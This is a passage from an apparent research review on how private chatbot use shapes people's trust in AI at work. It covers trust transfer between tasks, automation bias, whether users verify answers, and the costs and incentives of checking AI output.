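A year of private use may make a belief firmer as well as higher. The experiment could not study this, because participants used the assistant for the first time that day. Under the rule, if the officer's 80% rests on a hundred earlier answers, a wrong first answer should lower it by less than 1 point. That is reasonable if all hundred are evidence about the assistant's accuracy on contracts, but if they are only evidence about packing lists, she will be slow to learn how accurate it is on contracts.

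### Whether carrying a belief over is a mistake

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational person would approach each unrelated task afresh, so they count any carry-over as a bias. That is correct only if performance on one task gives no information about performance on another, and participants had some reason to think that it does. They were told that a single assistant would help with every task. If it had just answered nine in ten picture questions correctly, they could reasonably infer that it was well built.

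A person who updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, would carry a belief about one of the system's skills over to another to the extent that they expect the two to be correlated. In the simplest case, the person is equally uncertain about both skills, and the uncertainty in each follows a bell curve. The correct carry-over then equals the correlation they expect. If that correlation is 0.3, finding the system 10 points better than expected on the first task should raise their estimate for the second by 3 points, which is about how much participants raised theirs.

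Carrying beliefs over would have misled people in this experiment, because the researchers had fixed the three accuracies at 30, 60 and 90 percent. Any chatbot that people used after the most accurate one had to be less accurate. But participants couldn't have known that, so their carry-over alone doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on whether people expect the right amount of correlation. The 203 participants answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of twelve, they estimated how many a partner had answered correctly. The partner was either another person or an AI system chosen to match the people's scores on each topic. Two thirds of the participants saw the partner's real score after each set.

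Participants expected the AI's scores on different topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the actual correlations were similar. They learned that the partner was better at some topics than others, but after sixteen sets their estimates for each topic were still too close to the partner's overall average. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Their AI systems were weak by current standards, and a trivia quiz is very different from office work. Still, the result suggests that some carry-over is reasonable and that people tend to carry over too much with AI.

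The contracts officer doesn't know how closely a chatbot's skill at the tasks she uses it for at home is related to its skill at summarising contracts, so she can't tell exactly how much her good experience at home should count. She would probably be wrong to ignore it, and also wrong to give it as much weight as having watched the chatbot summarise contracts.

### Which experiences people generalise from

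People apply their experience with a chatbot to some new tasks but not others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for what a person comes to believe about how a model will answer one question after seeing how it answered another. A user who sees a chatbot solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage school arithmetic but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature.

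To measure how beliefs about a chatbot's accuracy carry over to new tasks, researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. The questions came from 79 tests covering subjects such as law, chemistry and logical puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would lead them to do so. They concentrated on those pairs and collected 18,972 examples in total.

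People's beliefs about a chatbot's accuracy changed in a regular enough way that a small language model could predict the changes from the text of the questions. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry made people doubt the chatbot on human metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy did not raise their trust in its arithmetic. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. Across randomly drawn pairs of questions, the small model predicted a change of mind 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

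This seems to conflict with the finding that beliefs carried over between grammar, travel and pictures, which have little to do with each other, but there are at least two ways to reconcile the results. First, Vafa's respondents saw a single answer, while Biswas's participants saw ten and could form a general impression. Second, the survey measured how much each person's own belief changed, so general optimism about AI did not add to the effect. The same was true of the appendix analysis where carry-over nearly vanished. Both results are consistent with the idea that one success on an unrelated task changes beliefs little, and that general attitudes account for much of the rest of the carry-over.

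Vafa and colleagues also asked whether people's generalisations matched what models could do. For users willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, the match was best for GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models they tested. But for users who demanded 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, which the researchers attribute to its successes making people overconfident about other questions. The scores in that comparison ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the models are now several generations old. More capable models could still cause overconfidence in this way, since they give people more successes to generalise from. But they also fail less often, which leaves fewer failures for people to misjudge, so the net effect for current models could go either way.

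Similarity between tasks also matters. On this point, Sun and colleagues cite a study of robots that Soh, Xie and colleagues first presented in 2018 and published in full as *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019). The researchers asked 32 people how much they trusted a robot to do three tasks, let them watch it succeed or fail at two others, and then asked again. One part of the study used a real robot that picked up household objects or found its way around a room, and the other used a simulated car that parked or drove in traffic.

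After people watched the household robot do a task, their trust in it for another task of the same kind differed by only 0.28 points, on a seven-point scale, from their trust in it for the task they had seen. For a task of a different kind, the gap was 1.78 points. Watching the robot also changed people's trust in it for the different kind of task, but by less. For example, someone who has watched a robot lift a bottle will trust it about as much to lift a can, and will slightly revise their trust in its ability to find the door.

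Soh and colleagues also found that trust carried over more easily from difficult tasks to easy ones than from easy tasks to difficult ones. People who had watched the car succeed at a difficult manoeuvre trusted it with easier ones, while those who had watched it succeed at an easy manoeuvre were more reserved about harder ones, with a gap of 2.43 points compared with 1.25 for the first group. This counts against the second link in the chain from home to work. If a forty-page supplier agreement looks harder to the officer than a packing list, a year of good packing lists should do little to make her trust the chatbot with the agreement. The sample was small, and watching two demonstrations is very different from using a product for a year, but research on chatbots has found the same asymmetry.

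### Judging a chatbot by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI system as they would judge a person, by assuming that whatever is hard for humans is hard for it too. This works well for people, because someone who can do calculus can nearly always add, and someone who can't add will almost certainly fail at calculus. Success on a hard task is therefore strong evidence of a person's ability, success on an easy task is weak evidence of it, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence against it.

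One study tested how people predict ChatGPT's performance using multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school assessment, with difficulty measured by the share of people who got each problem wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. Participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for humans. Their predictions fell by about a third of a point for each additional point of difficulty, compared with about two thirds of a point when they were predicting a human's performance. Participants thus adjusted for the difference between people and ChatGPT, but only about half as much as they needed to. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when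 it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

In private use, this effect depends on which tasks a person thinks are hard. The officer's packing lists should do little to raise her expectations of the chatbot. But if it once turned her notes into a fluent letter in Portuguese, a language she can't write, that would seem remarkable to her, even though translation is among the tasks chatbots do most reliably. A few results like that could raise her expectations more than hundreds of small chores.

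Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether experience corrects the error. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or to an AI system, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The problems were coloured blue if they were easy for people and green if they were hard. Humans got 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones right. The AI got 66% of each colour right, so the best policy was to use it only for green problems.

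At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both colours when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. When the researchers described it as a "black box" and removed the human-like features, only 15% did, and the share who picked the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. These percentages are rough because each group had fewer than sixty people, but they suggest that people are more likely to assume an AI has a person's pattern of strengths when it behaves like a person. The researchers' model predicts the same tendency for a firm. After the firm sees the AI beat humans at one task, it infers that the AI is generally able and gives it the other task too.

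People expect chatbots to resemble humans in their choices as well as their accuracy. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what the model GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in a series of decisions, including how to divide money with someone else. Their average predictions were much closer to what people choose than to what the model chose. A manager who lets a chatbot make small purchasing decisions might therefore wrongly expect it to weigh them roughly as he would.

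### Distrust carries over too

If beliefs transfer, bad experiences in private use should also leave some people with too low an opinion of chatbots at work. Dreyfuss and Raux found this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. The answers were equally useless, but only some were mistakes a person might make. For instance, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food.

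Parents' trust in the chatbot, Dewey, fell 75% more after strange mistakes than after understandable ones. Among those who saw understandable mistakes, 49% then chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones. Dewey's answers were mostly very good, and a strange mistake was not a sign that it was worse in general. Someone who sees a few absurd errors at home could therefore reject a product that would have been useful at work.

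Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured how an AI system's confident errors affect users' later trust in it. Participants saw a simulated AI system's answers and its stated confidence, decided whether each answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. In the first experiment, five confident but wrong answers reduced the average bet to about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw them. Bets had not recovered by the end of the session, about 45 questions later.

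Dhuliawala and colleagues then mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents for that subject and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, for the other. Each question was labelled by subject, so participants could easily have kept the two apart. In ordinary use, the boundary between kinds of task is less clear, which might make distrust spread further.

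Distrust can also spread between products. Biswas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who had encountered one poorly performing algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones. But this has limits, because people apparently keep track of who was at fault when they can see it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan in which a technician either did or did not make a mistake that had to be corrected, in some versions with an AI system's help. Mistakes lowered people's opinion of the technician but hardly affected their trust in the AI or, as far as the study could detect, in the two working together.

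These results make it hard to say whether private use raises or lowers people's overall confidence in a chatbot's accuracy. Errors that people notice seem to affect their beliefs more than successes do, and this effect carries over to other tasks. A year of private use should therefore leave people too confident mainly if they noticed few errors, either because the chatbot made few or because they missed them.

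### When errors go unnoticed

In most of these experiments, participants found out at once whether the AI was right. This lets researchers measure learning precisely, and Biswas and colleagues point out that some real uses work the same way. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code soon sees whether it crashes. But when a chatbot lists the unusual clauses in a contract and leaves one out, the user gets no immediate feedback and may discover the omission only in a dispute two years later, or not at all.

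In the following example, all the figures are invented except the rate of carry-over. Two colleagues start using a chatbot to flag unusual clauses. From using it at home, one believes that it is right 95% of the time, and the other believes 70%. If beliefs carry over at the rate in Biswas's headline results, this 25-point difference shrinks to between 7 and 11 points at the start of the new task. With a 9-point difference, the first colleague might start at 85% and the second at 76%.

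On this task the chatbot gets 75 of every 100 contracts right. The colleagues notice only one error in five, so they catch 5 of the 25 errors and miss the other 20. To both of them, the chatbot seems to have got 95 contracts right. The first colleague's experience at work has now confirmed the belief he brought from home, although that belief is 20 points too high.

The Beta-Binomial rule gives the two colleagues' final beliefs. The figures below assume that each starting belief carries as much weight as twenty answers, and that both colleagues update fully, counting every answer as correct unless they caught an error in it.

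| Belief at the start of the task | After 100 contracts, if they notice every error | After 100 contracts, if they notice one error in five |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 77% | 93% |
| 76% | 75% | 92% |

The colleagues started 9 points apart and end less than 2 points apart in either column. Whether they notice errors changes each colleague's estimate by about 17 points. The second colleague's case is more telling because his estimate was almost exactly right until his experience made it wrong. Someone who moves only half as far at each step, as people did in the experiment, would approach 95% more slowly.

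Missing feedback can therefore matter more than the beliefs people form by using a chatbot at home. A company's staff could be overconfident about a chatbot even if none of them had ever used one privately.

The same arithmetic explains why such users have trouble telling good tasks from bad ones. If a is the chatbot's real accuracy and d is the share of errors a user notices, the accuracy the user sees is 1 − d(1 − a). If the user notices one error in five, a chatbot that is right 75% of the time appears to be right 95% of the time, and one that is right 50% of the time appears to be right 90% of the time. A 25-point drop in accuracy looks like a 5-point drop, so the officer could move from a task the chatbot does well to one it does badly and hardly notice the change.

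There is some direct evidence that people miss errors in a chatbot's work. *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, a news report on a psychology paper, describes people who used ChatGPT to answer twenty logic questions like those in law school admission tests. They got about 13 right and thought they had got about 17. They were judging their own final answers, not the chatbot's, so the gap may partly reflect ordinary overconfidence. But the report adds that although they scored higher than people who worked alone, they judged their performance less accurately.

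The illustration assumes that both colleagues notice the same share of errors, so it leaves out one way the belief from home could have a lasting effect. If the more trusting colleague looks less carefully and notices only one error in ten, the chatbot will appear to him to be right 97.5% of the time, and his trust will have helped produce the evidence that supports it. How much the starting belief matters in the long run depends on whether trust or experience does reduce checking in this way.

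The illustration also depends on the colleagues wrongly counting every contract in which they saw no problem as one the chatbot got right. Suppose one of them instead picks 20 of the 100 contracts at random and reads them carefully. He can expect to find about five errors, no more than he caught before. But if he divides those five by the 20 contracts he read, rather than all 100, he gets an error rate of 25% and so the correct accuracy figure of 75%.

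## Whether experience with AI makes people check less

A person who has used a chatbot for a year has had more chances than a beginner to see it make mistakes and to get used to accepting its answers. Either could have the larger effect on how carefully she checks AI output at work. A contracts officer might read her first AI summary of a supplier contract carefully because she remembers a chatbot telling her that a museum was open when it was shut, or she might have stopped thinking about mistakes months ago.

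Researchers use "experience with AI" to mean how often people use it, how much they know about how it works, or how good they are at the task itself. Many studies merge these, but they seem to affect checking differently. A year of private use gives the officer mainly the first kind of experience, since it teaches her little about language models and nothing about contracts.

### Findings from before chatbots

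The students in Skitka's flying experiment were new to the automated aid, and when it failed to announce events, they missed ones they would otherwise have noticed. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that experts make such errors as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not get rid of them.

Medical researchers often count "negative consultations", in which a doctor reaches the right answer alone, then changes to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice from a computer. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues put the rate at 6% to 11% across several medical fields. According to *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), that review also found that experience may reduce overreliance, although experienced users still make these errors.

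Newer AI systems produce a similar figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates visible. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. Of the 560 judgements made with AI, 38 (7%) followed the AI from the right side to the wrong one, and 29 followed it from wrong to right.

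The 7% is hard to interpret. An expert can make this error only after being right alone and then seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Many of the 560 judgements did not meet these conditions, so the error rate among those that did must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 may be cases where the expert would have changed their answer anyway. On average, the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth.

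### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared people with different amounts of AI experience to learn whether experience changes how readily people follow AI. The participants were about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

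They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, the time limit was 7 or 10 seconds, and some or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features were hidden. After most of their answers, they saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then keep or switch their answer. The researchers chose the recommendation's source and whether it was right at random. They also varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained or as still in training.

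They switched after 23% of recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn estimated how the chance of switching in response to the AI's advice varied with a person's background in AI, adjusting for age, education and other characteristics.

| Background in AI | How the researchers measured it | Chance of switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Having heard or read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
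| Experience | Programming experience, and having used an application and recognised it as AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | Two quiz questions about AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | All of the above | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They suggest that people with no background in AI are wary of it, people with a little rely on it too readily, and people with a lot know when to question it. If that is right, a year of private chatbot use could put the officer near the point where overreliance is greatest.

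The results support this idea less strongly than they seem to. The most striking figures, 19%, 29% and 22%, are for people who had heard or read about AI, whether or not they had used it. The measure of experience is closer to private use, but its peak was lower. It also combined using AI with knowing how to program, a skill people don't gain by planning holidays with a chatbot.

The fall at the high end is also uncertain. The researchers fitted a curve with a squared term. For the combined index, x, the logarithm of the odds of switching changed by

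1.289x − 1.547x²

This expression is largest when x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, but three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. The fitted curve therefore only rises over the range where most people scored. The 16% at the far end appears to be the value for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. The unadjusted averages also peak near the middle of the respondents and then fall, so the formula alone did not create the decline. But the decline depends on the relatively few people who had high scores.

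Switching also isn't always overreliance, since a person may be replacing a wrong answer with the AI's right one. Participants had good reason to want advice, because they averaged only 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, hardly better than chance. In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn compare switches from wrong to right with switches from right to wrong. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. People with more background may therefore have judged better when to follow the AI, which matters more than how often they followed it.

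The respondents already had their background in AI before the study, so whatever led some of them to read about AI or learn to program may also have affected how they treated advice. They also had only a few seconds per picture and no second source, so they could accept or reject a recommendation but not check it, whereas the officer can check one by opening the contract.

### What chatbot users do when they can check

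Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 participants six multiple-choice questions each. A chatbot's answer to each question was already on the screen, with links to sources, and three of the six answers were wrong. For example, when the question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the chatbot's answer was a mosquito, but the correct answer was a tigress from Champawat. Participants could question the chatbot further, search Google or visit any other website, while a browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they opened.

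Most people either always checked or never did. Of the participants, 82 opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. People checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but the researchers detected no effect of whether its answer was right. They also detected no effect of how many questions the person had already answered, so a few minutes with the chatbot apparently did not change people's habits.

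People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other pages. This conflicts with Pyae's survey, which found no detectable relation between trust and checking. 67% of respondents said they double-checked information before acting on it, and 8.5% said they rarely verified anything. Pyae argues that frequent users check out of habit, whether or not they trust the chatbot. The browser records partly support this, since the same people checked question after question, but those people tended to trust chatbots less.

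The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Pyae asked people how often they check, while Yazan and colleagues recorded it. But they asked about trust only at the end, after the chatbot had given three wrong answers. Participants who checked were more likely to have caught those errors and may have trusted chatbots less as a result. Checking may therefore have lowered trust, which would explain some of the relation between the two.

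Neither study directly compares how much frequent and occasional users check. Almost all of Pyae's respondents used a chatbot at least weekly. Yazan and colleagues asked how often people used chatbots but left the answer out of their models because it overlapped with two other measures. Frequent users had higher trust (r = .33) and higher "chatbot literacy" (r = .41), which was their own rating of how well they understood seven terms related to AI.

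Trust and literacy had opposite effects when the chatbot was wrong. Participants one standard deviation higher on trust had about 30% lower odds of finding the right answer, while those one standard deviation higher on literacy had about 50% higher odds. Literacy did not detectably increase checking, but Yazan and colleagues suggest that it helps people judge what they read when they do check.

The study's coefficients allow a rough estimate of what this means for frequent users. Multiplying each correlation by the matching effect on the log-odds of a right answer gives

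(0.33 × −0.37) + (0.41 × 0.41) ≈ 0.05

which is close to nothing. The same calculation for the odds of opening a non-AI page gives about −0.66, a clear drop. On these figures, frequent users would check outside sources less often but do about as well as others when the chatbot was wrong. The calculation assumes that use matters only through trust and literacy, and the effect of literacy on checking was itself too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It does show how experience could reduce checking without causing more errors.

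Checking may also have been less useful in this study than it would be at work. Participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more likely to answer correctly, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which web sources disagree or are easy to misread. The officer can settle a question about a notice period by reading the contract, so she would lose more if she stopped checking it than Yazan's participants did by not searching the web. The participants may also have been unusual, since most people who began the survey left when it asked them to install the browser extension.

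### Whether heavy use leads to reliance

People who use chatbots a lot tend to trust them more. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for those who used it less often. One of Yazan's participants described how this can happen: "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

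The correlation could also arise because people who trust ChatGPT choose to use it more. Frequent users' high trust may also be justified if they have learned which tasks it does well. To show that heavy use harms judgement, a study would have to find that heavy users are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, came close to testing this. They showed 338 people AI-generated health information next to the text it was based on. They randomly assigned participants to see correct or incorrect information, and randomly highlighted important passages for some of them. Participants rated how much they trusted the information and answered a questionnaire about their "learned dependency" on generative AI. Ibrahim and colleagues describe dependency as a pattern of using AI in place of one's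 own judgement and learning, which differs from the single failures of judgement that count as overreliance.

People trusted correct information more than incorrect information, but dependent people made less of a distinction. If d is a person's score for dependency, the gap in trust was

2.107 − 0.399d

so it was about 1.3 points at a score of 2 and about 0.5 points at a score of 4. Most of the change came from incorrect information, which people trusted about 0.28 points more for each extra point of dependency. Highlighting made no detectable difference. Because the source text was on the screen, anyone who compared the two carefully could have found the errors, so a smaller gap suggests less careful comparison. But Ahmed and colleagues measured trust and did not record what people read.

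Although the experiment was randomised, it did not randomise dependency on AI. People who find health information hard to judge may rely on AI for that reason, and they would have struggled to spot the errors even if they had never used it. The questionnaire also measured dependency rather than hours of use, and someone can use a chatbot every day without feeling dependent on it.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) did assign exposure to AI at random, though only for part of one session. They asked 300 people to plan four events, including a camping trip. About half received AI-written advice for the second and third events. The researchers had secretly deleted three important steps from each piece of advice. People with advice included 18% of those steps in their plans, compared with 25% for people without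 it. Advice still made plans more complete overall, with 55.5% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 43.5% for plans made without advice.

Advice also made people more confident in the AI's help with the event they had just planned. By the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, Colombatto and colleagues could no longer detect a difference in confidence between the groups. People who were more confident in the AI were no less likely to supply the missing steps. The presence of the advice seems to have been enough to make people overlook things, as with the aid in Skitka's experiment, rather than the advice having to raise their opinion of the AI first. This counts against the third link in the chain from home to work, in which beliefs reduce checking.

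In a separate study of 200 people who could choose whether to get advice, those who more frequently used generative AI wrote plans closer to the AI's text. The correlation was weak (r = .16), so frequency of use accounted for less than 3% of the variation. Frequent users were no more likely than others to ask for advice.

Evidence from real jobs comes mostly from surveys. Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work (*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, 2025). Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, and workers who were more confident in their own ability reported more. These reports relied on memory, and workers may have recalled little thinking about tasks they found easy because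 those tasks needed little. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that trust in AI reduces checking at work, and they suggest that confidence in one's own skill increases it.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About two thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Unchecked use is therefore common, but this doesn't show that experience causes it. An employee who had once used a trivial summary without checking it and one who did the same with contracts every day could both have answered yes.

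### When use lowers trust

Heavy use can also make people more sceptical. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84%, while the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to 33%. This shows that trust doesn't always rise as more people use AI. It doesn't prove that use changed anyone's mind, because different people answer each year and later adopters may have been more sceptical from the start.

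Programmers also get the quick feedback that private users often lack. Two students Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed changed how much they trusted ChatGPT after checking its answers. A postgraduate in biomedical AI had begun to trust it for gathering information, until he looked up the references it gave him and found that they didn't exist. A computer science undergraduate checked its answers, found them accurate or nearly so, and came to trust it more, although not for important tasks.

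The order in which people see an AI system's strengths and weaknesses can also affect how much they rely on it. Romeo and Conti describe a 2022 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated the system. In private use, many people probably see a chatbot's strengths first, since they tend to start with easy tasks. Someone whose first request produced an absurd answer may underestimate the chatbot instead.

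Knowing how AI works seems to lower trust even among people who use it often. In the Edinburgh survey, students who said they understood how language models work rated their trust at 3.06, compared with 3.35 for those who didn't or weren't sure. This difference remained after Bouyzourn and Birch controlled for frequency of use. Simply feeling familiar with language models made no detectable difference. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) likewise found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. The paper attributes this to a sense that AI is magical, which fades with knowledge.

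These results concern trust and willingness to use AI, but a person who distrusts every answer equally is no better at finding the wrong ones. Yazan's results are more useful here because they show that people with higher chatbot literacy more often reached the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, without doing detectably worse when it was right. The literacy measure relied on people's ratings of their own understanding, so it may partly reflect general education or confidence with computers.

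### Skill at the task

The evidence is strongest for skill at the task itself. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that professional experience was the most important protection against automation bias. Two of the medical experiments they describe compare doctors with different levels of expertise. In one, radiologists rated mammograms, and in the other, doctors interpreted recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs).

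| Readers | Accuracy when the advice was not wrong | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| ECGs, doctors outside cardiology training | 86% | 27% |
| ECGs, doctors training in cardiology | 85% | 42% |

The groups were almost equally accurate as long as the advice wasn't wrong, so a manager who looked only at ordinary results would see no reason to prefer the experts. The experts did better only when the AI was wrong, and even then its advice lowered the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists by 37 percentage points.

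Other studies found effects in the same direction. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. The average fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of professional experience, so it was about 0.18 lower for people with over 15 years in the field than for those with under five. Only two of the 28 experts had worked for less than five years, so the lower end of that comparison is uncertain. In the aircraft study, people who got every practice round right changed their answer to follow the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

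Relying less on AI is useful only if the answers people reject are wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* includes better evidence on this point, from 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds with an AI system's help. Those with training in wound care, and those who diagnosed better without help, were less likely to agree with the system's wrong recommendations. Experts may also differ from beginners in other ways, such as being more willing to contradict a machine. But in another experiment in the review, non-experts relied less on wrong predictions after researchers gave them knowledge of the subject, so at least some of the benefit probably comes from the knowledge itself.

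Seniority is a poor substitute for this kind of skill. Romeo and Conti also describe a study of 150 senior executives who made decisions about research investments. AI advice improved their decisions, but they overestimated how reliable it was and relied on it too much. An executive with decades of business experience may have very little experience judging the particular question the AI has answered.

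Horowitz and Kahn's curve is easy to misread for a similar reason. Romeo and Conti summarise it as a finding about AI literacy, but the two knowledge questions make up only a fifth of the index. The rest comes from programming, using applications and hearing about AI. One person could score in the middle of the index through knowledge alone and another through use alone, and the other evidence suggests that they would treat a chatbot's answer differently.

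The contracts officer's training therefore probably protects her more than her year with the chatbot does. If the chatbot gives a notice period of sixty days and she knows this kind of supplier always asks for ninety, she will look at the clause. Someone in the finance department who has used the same chatbot at home for just as long, but has never read a supplier contract, has no such reason to doubt that figure.

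However, her skill may not help with what the chatbot leaves out. In the mammogram experiment, experienced radiologists were less likely than beginners to accept a rating that was too high, but errors of omission were about equally common in every group. If the chatbot's list of unusual clauses left out an automatic price increase, the officer would recognise the clause at once, but only if she read the contract.

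## When checking is worth its cost, and how people supervise agents

Reading all forty pages of a contract would protect the officer against a missing clause, but it would use up most of the time the chatbot saves her. Nobody checks everything, so a skipped check doesn't by itself show that she trusts the chatbot too much. Skipping it was a mistake only if the expected benefit of checking outweighed the time and effort required.

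### What a check costs and what it saves

Suppose a check costs c, the chatbot's answer has a probability p of being wrong, a check catches a wrong answer with probability d, and an error that slips through causes a loss L. Without a check, the expected cost of an answer is p × L. With one, it is c + p × (1 − d) × L, because some errors get past the check. Checking therefore pays when

c < p × d × L

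For example, suppose looking up a notice period takes $5 of the officer's time and catches 80% of wrong answers, and each wrong answer that gets through costs $200. Checking then pays if more than about 3% of answers are wrong. If she believes 2% are wrong, she will skip the check.

| True error rate | Expected cost per contract without a check | Expected cost per contract with a check |
|---|---|---|
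| 2% | $4.00 | $5.80 |
| 10% | $20.00 | $9.00 |

Skipping the check is sensible if she is right about the 2%, because it saves $1.80 per contract, but lax if the true rate is 10%, because it then wastes $11 per contract. Someone who saw only that she didn't open the contract couldn't tell whether she was being sensible or lax.

A habit from home can also lead her to check too little at work, even when she knows exactly how often the chatbot is wrong in both places. Suppose that confirming a museum's opening hours takes 50 cents' worth of her time, and a wasted trip costs her $5. With the same 80% chance of catching an error, checking is worthwhile only if the chatbot is wrong more than 12.5% of the time. If it is wrong 5% of the time, she is right not to check. But if it also gets 5% of notice periods wrong, a check at work saves $8 on average and costs $5, so she would be wrong to skip it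 out of habit.

The rule treats each answer separately, so it leaves out what she can learn from a check about later answers. If the true error rate is 2%, checking 20 randomly chosen contracts would cost her $36 more than skipping the checks. If it is 10%, the checks would pay for themselves and give her about a four in five chance of catching at least one error, which might lead her to revise her estimate.

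### When someone else bears the loss

So far we have assumed that the same party does the checking and bears the loss from an error. An employee often spends her own time and effort on checking, while her employer bears most of the loss. If the officer bears a tenth of the $200 loss, she loses $20, and checking is worthwhile for her only when p exceeds about 31%.

Suppose she knows that 10% of the answers are wrong. Skipping the check then costs her $2 per contract on average, and checking costs her $5.40, so she skips it. Her employer would prefer that she checked. Her beliefs are accurate and the problem is her incentives, though her manager might conclude that she trusts the chatbot too much. Incentives, rather than too much trust, could also explain much of the evidence on unchecked use, including what employees reported in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey.

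Incentives can also lead a worker to check too much. If she is paid by the hour and nobody minds how long she takes, she loses very little by checking. If one bad error could get her fired, she may lose more from it than the company would.

Asking her how often she thinks the chatbot is wrong is one way to separate the two explanations. If she says 10% and still skips the check, overtrust is not the reason. An employer could also make staff bear a larger share of the losses. If they then checked more while their estimates of the error rate stayed the same, incentives would explain at least part of why they had checked too little.

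### An experiment with recruiters

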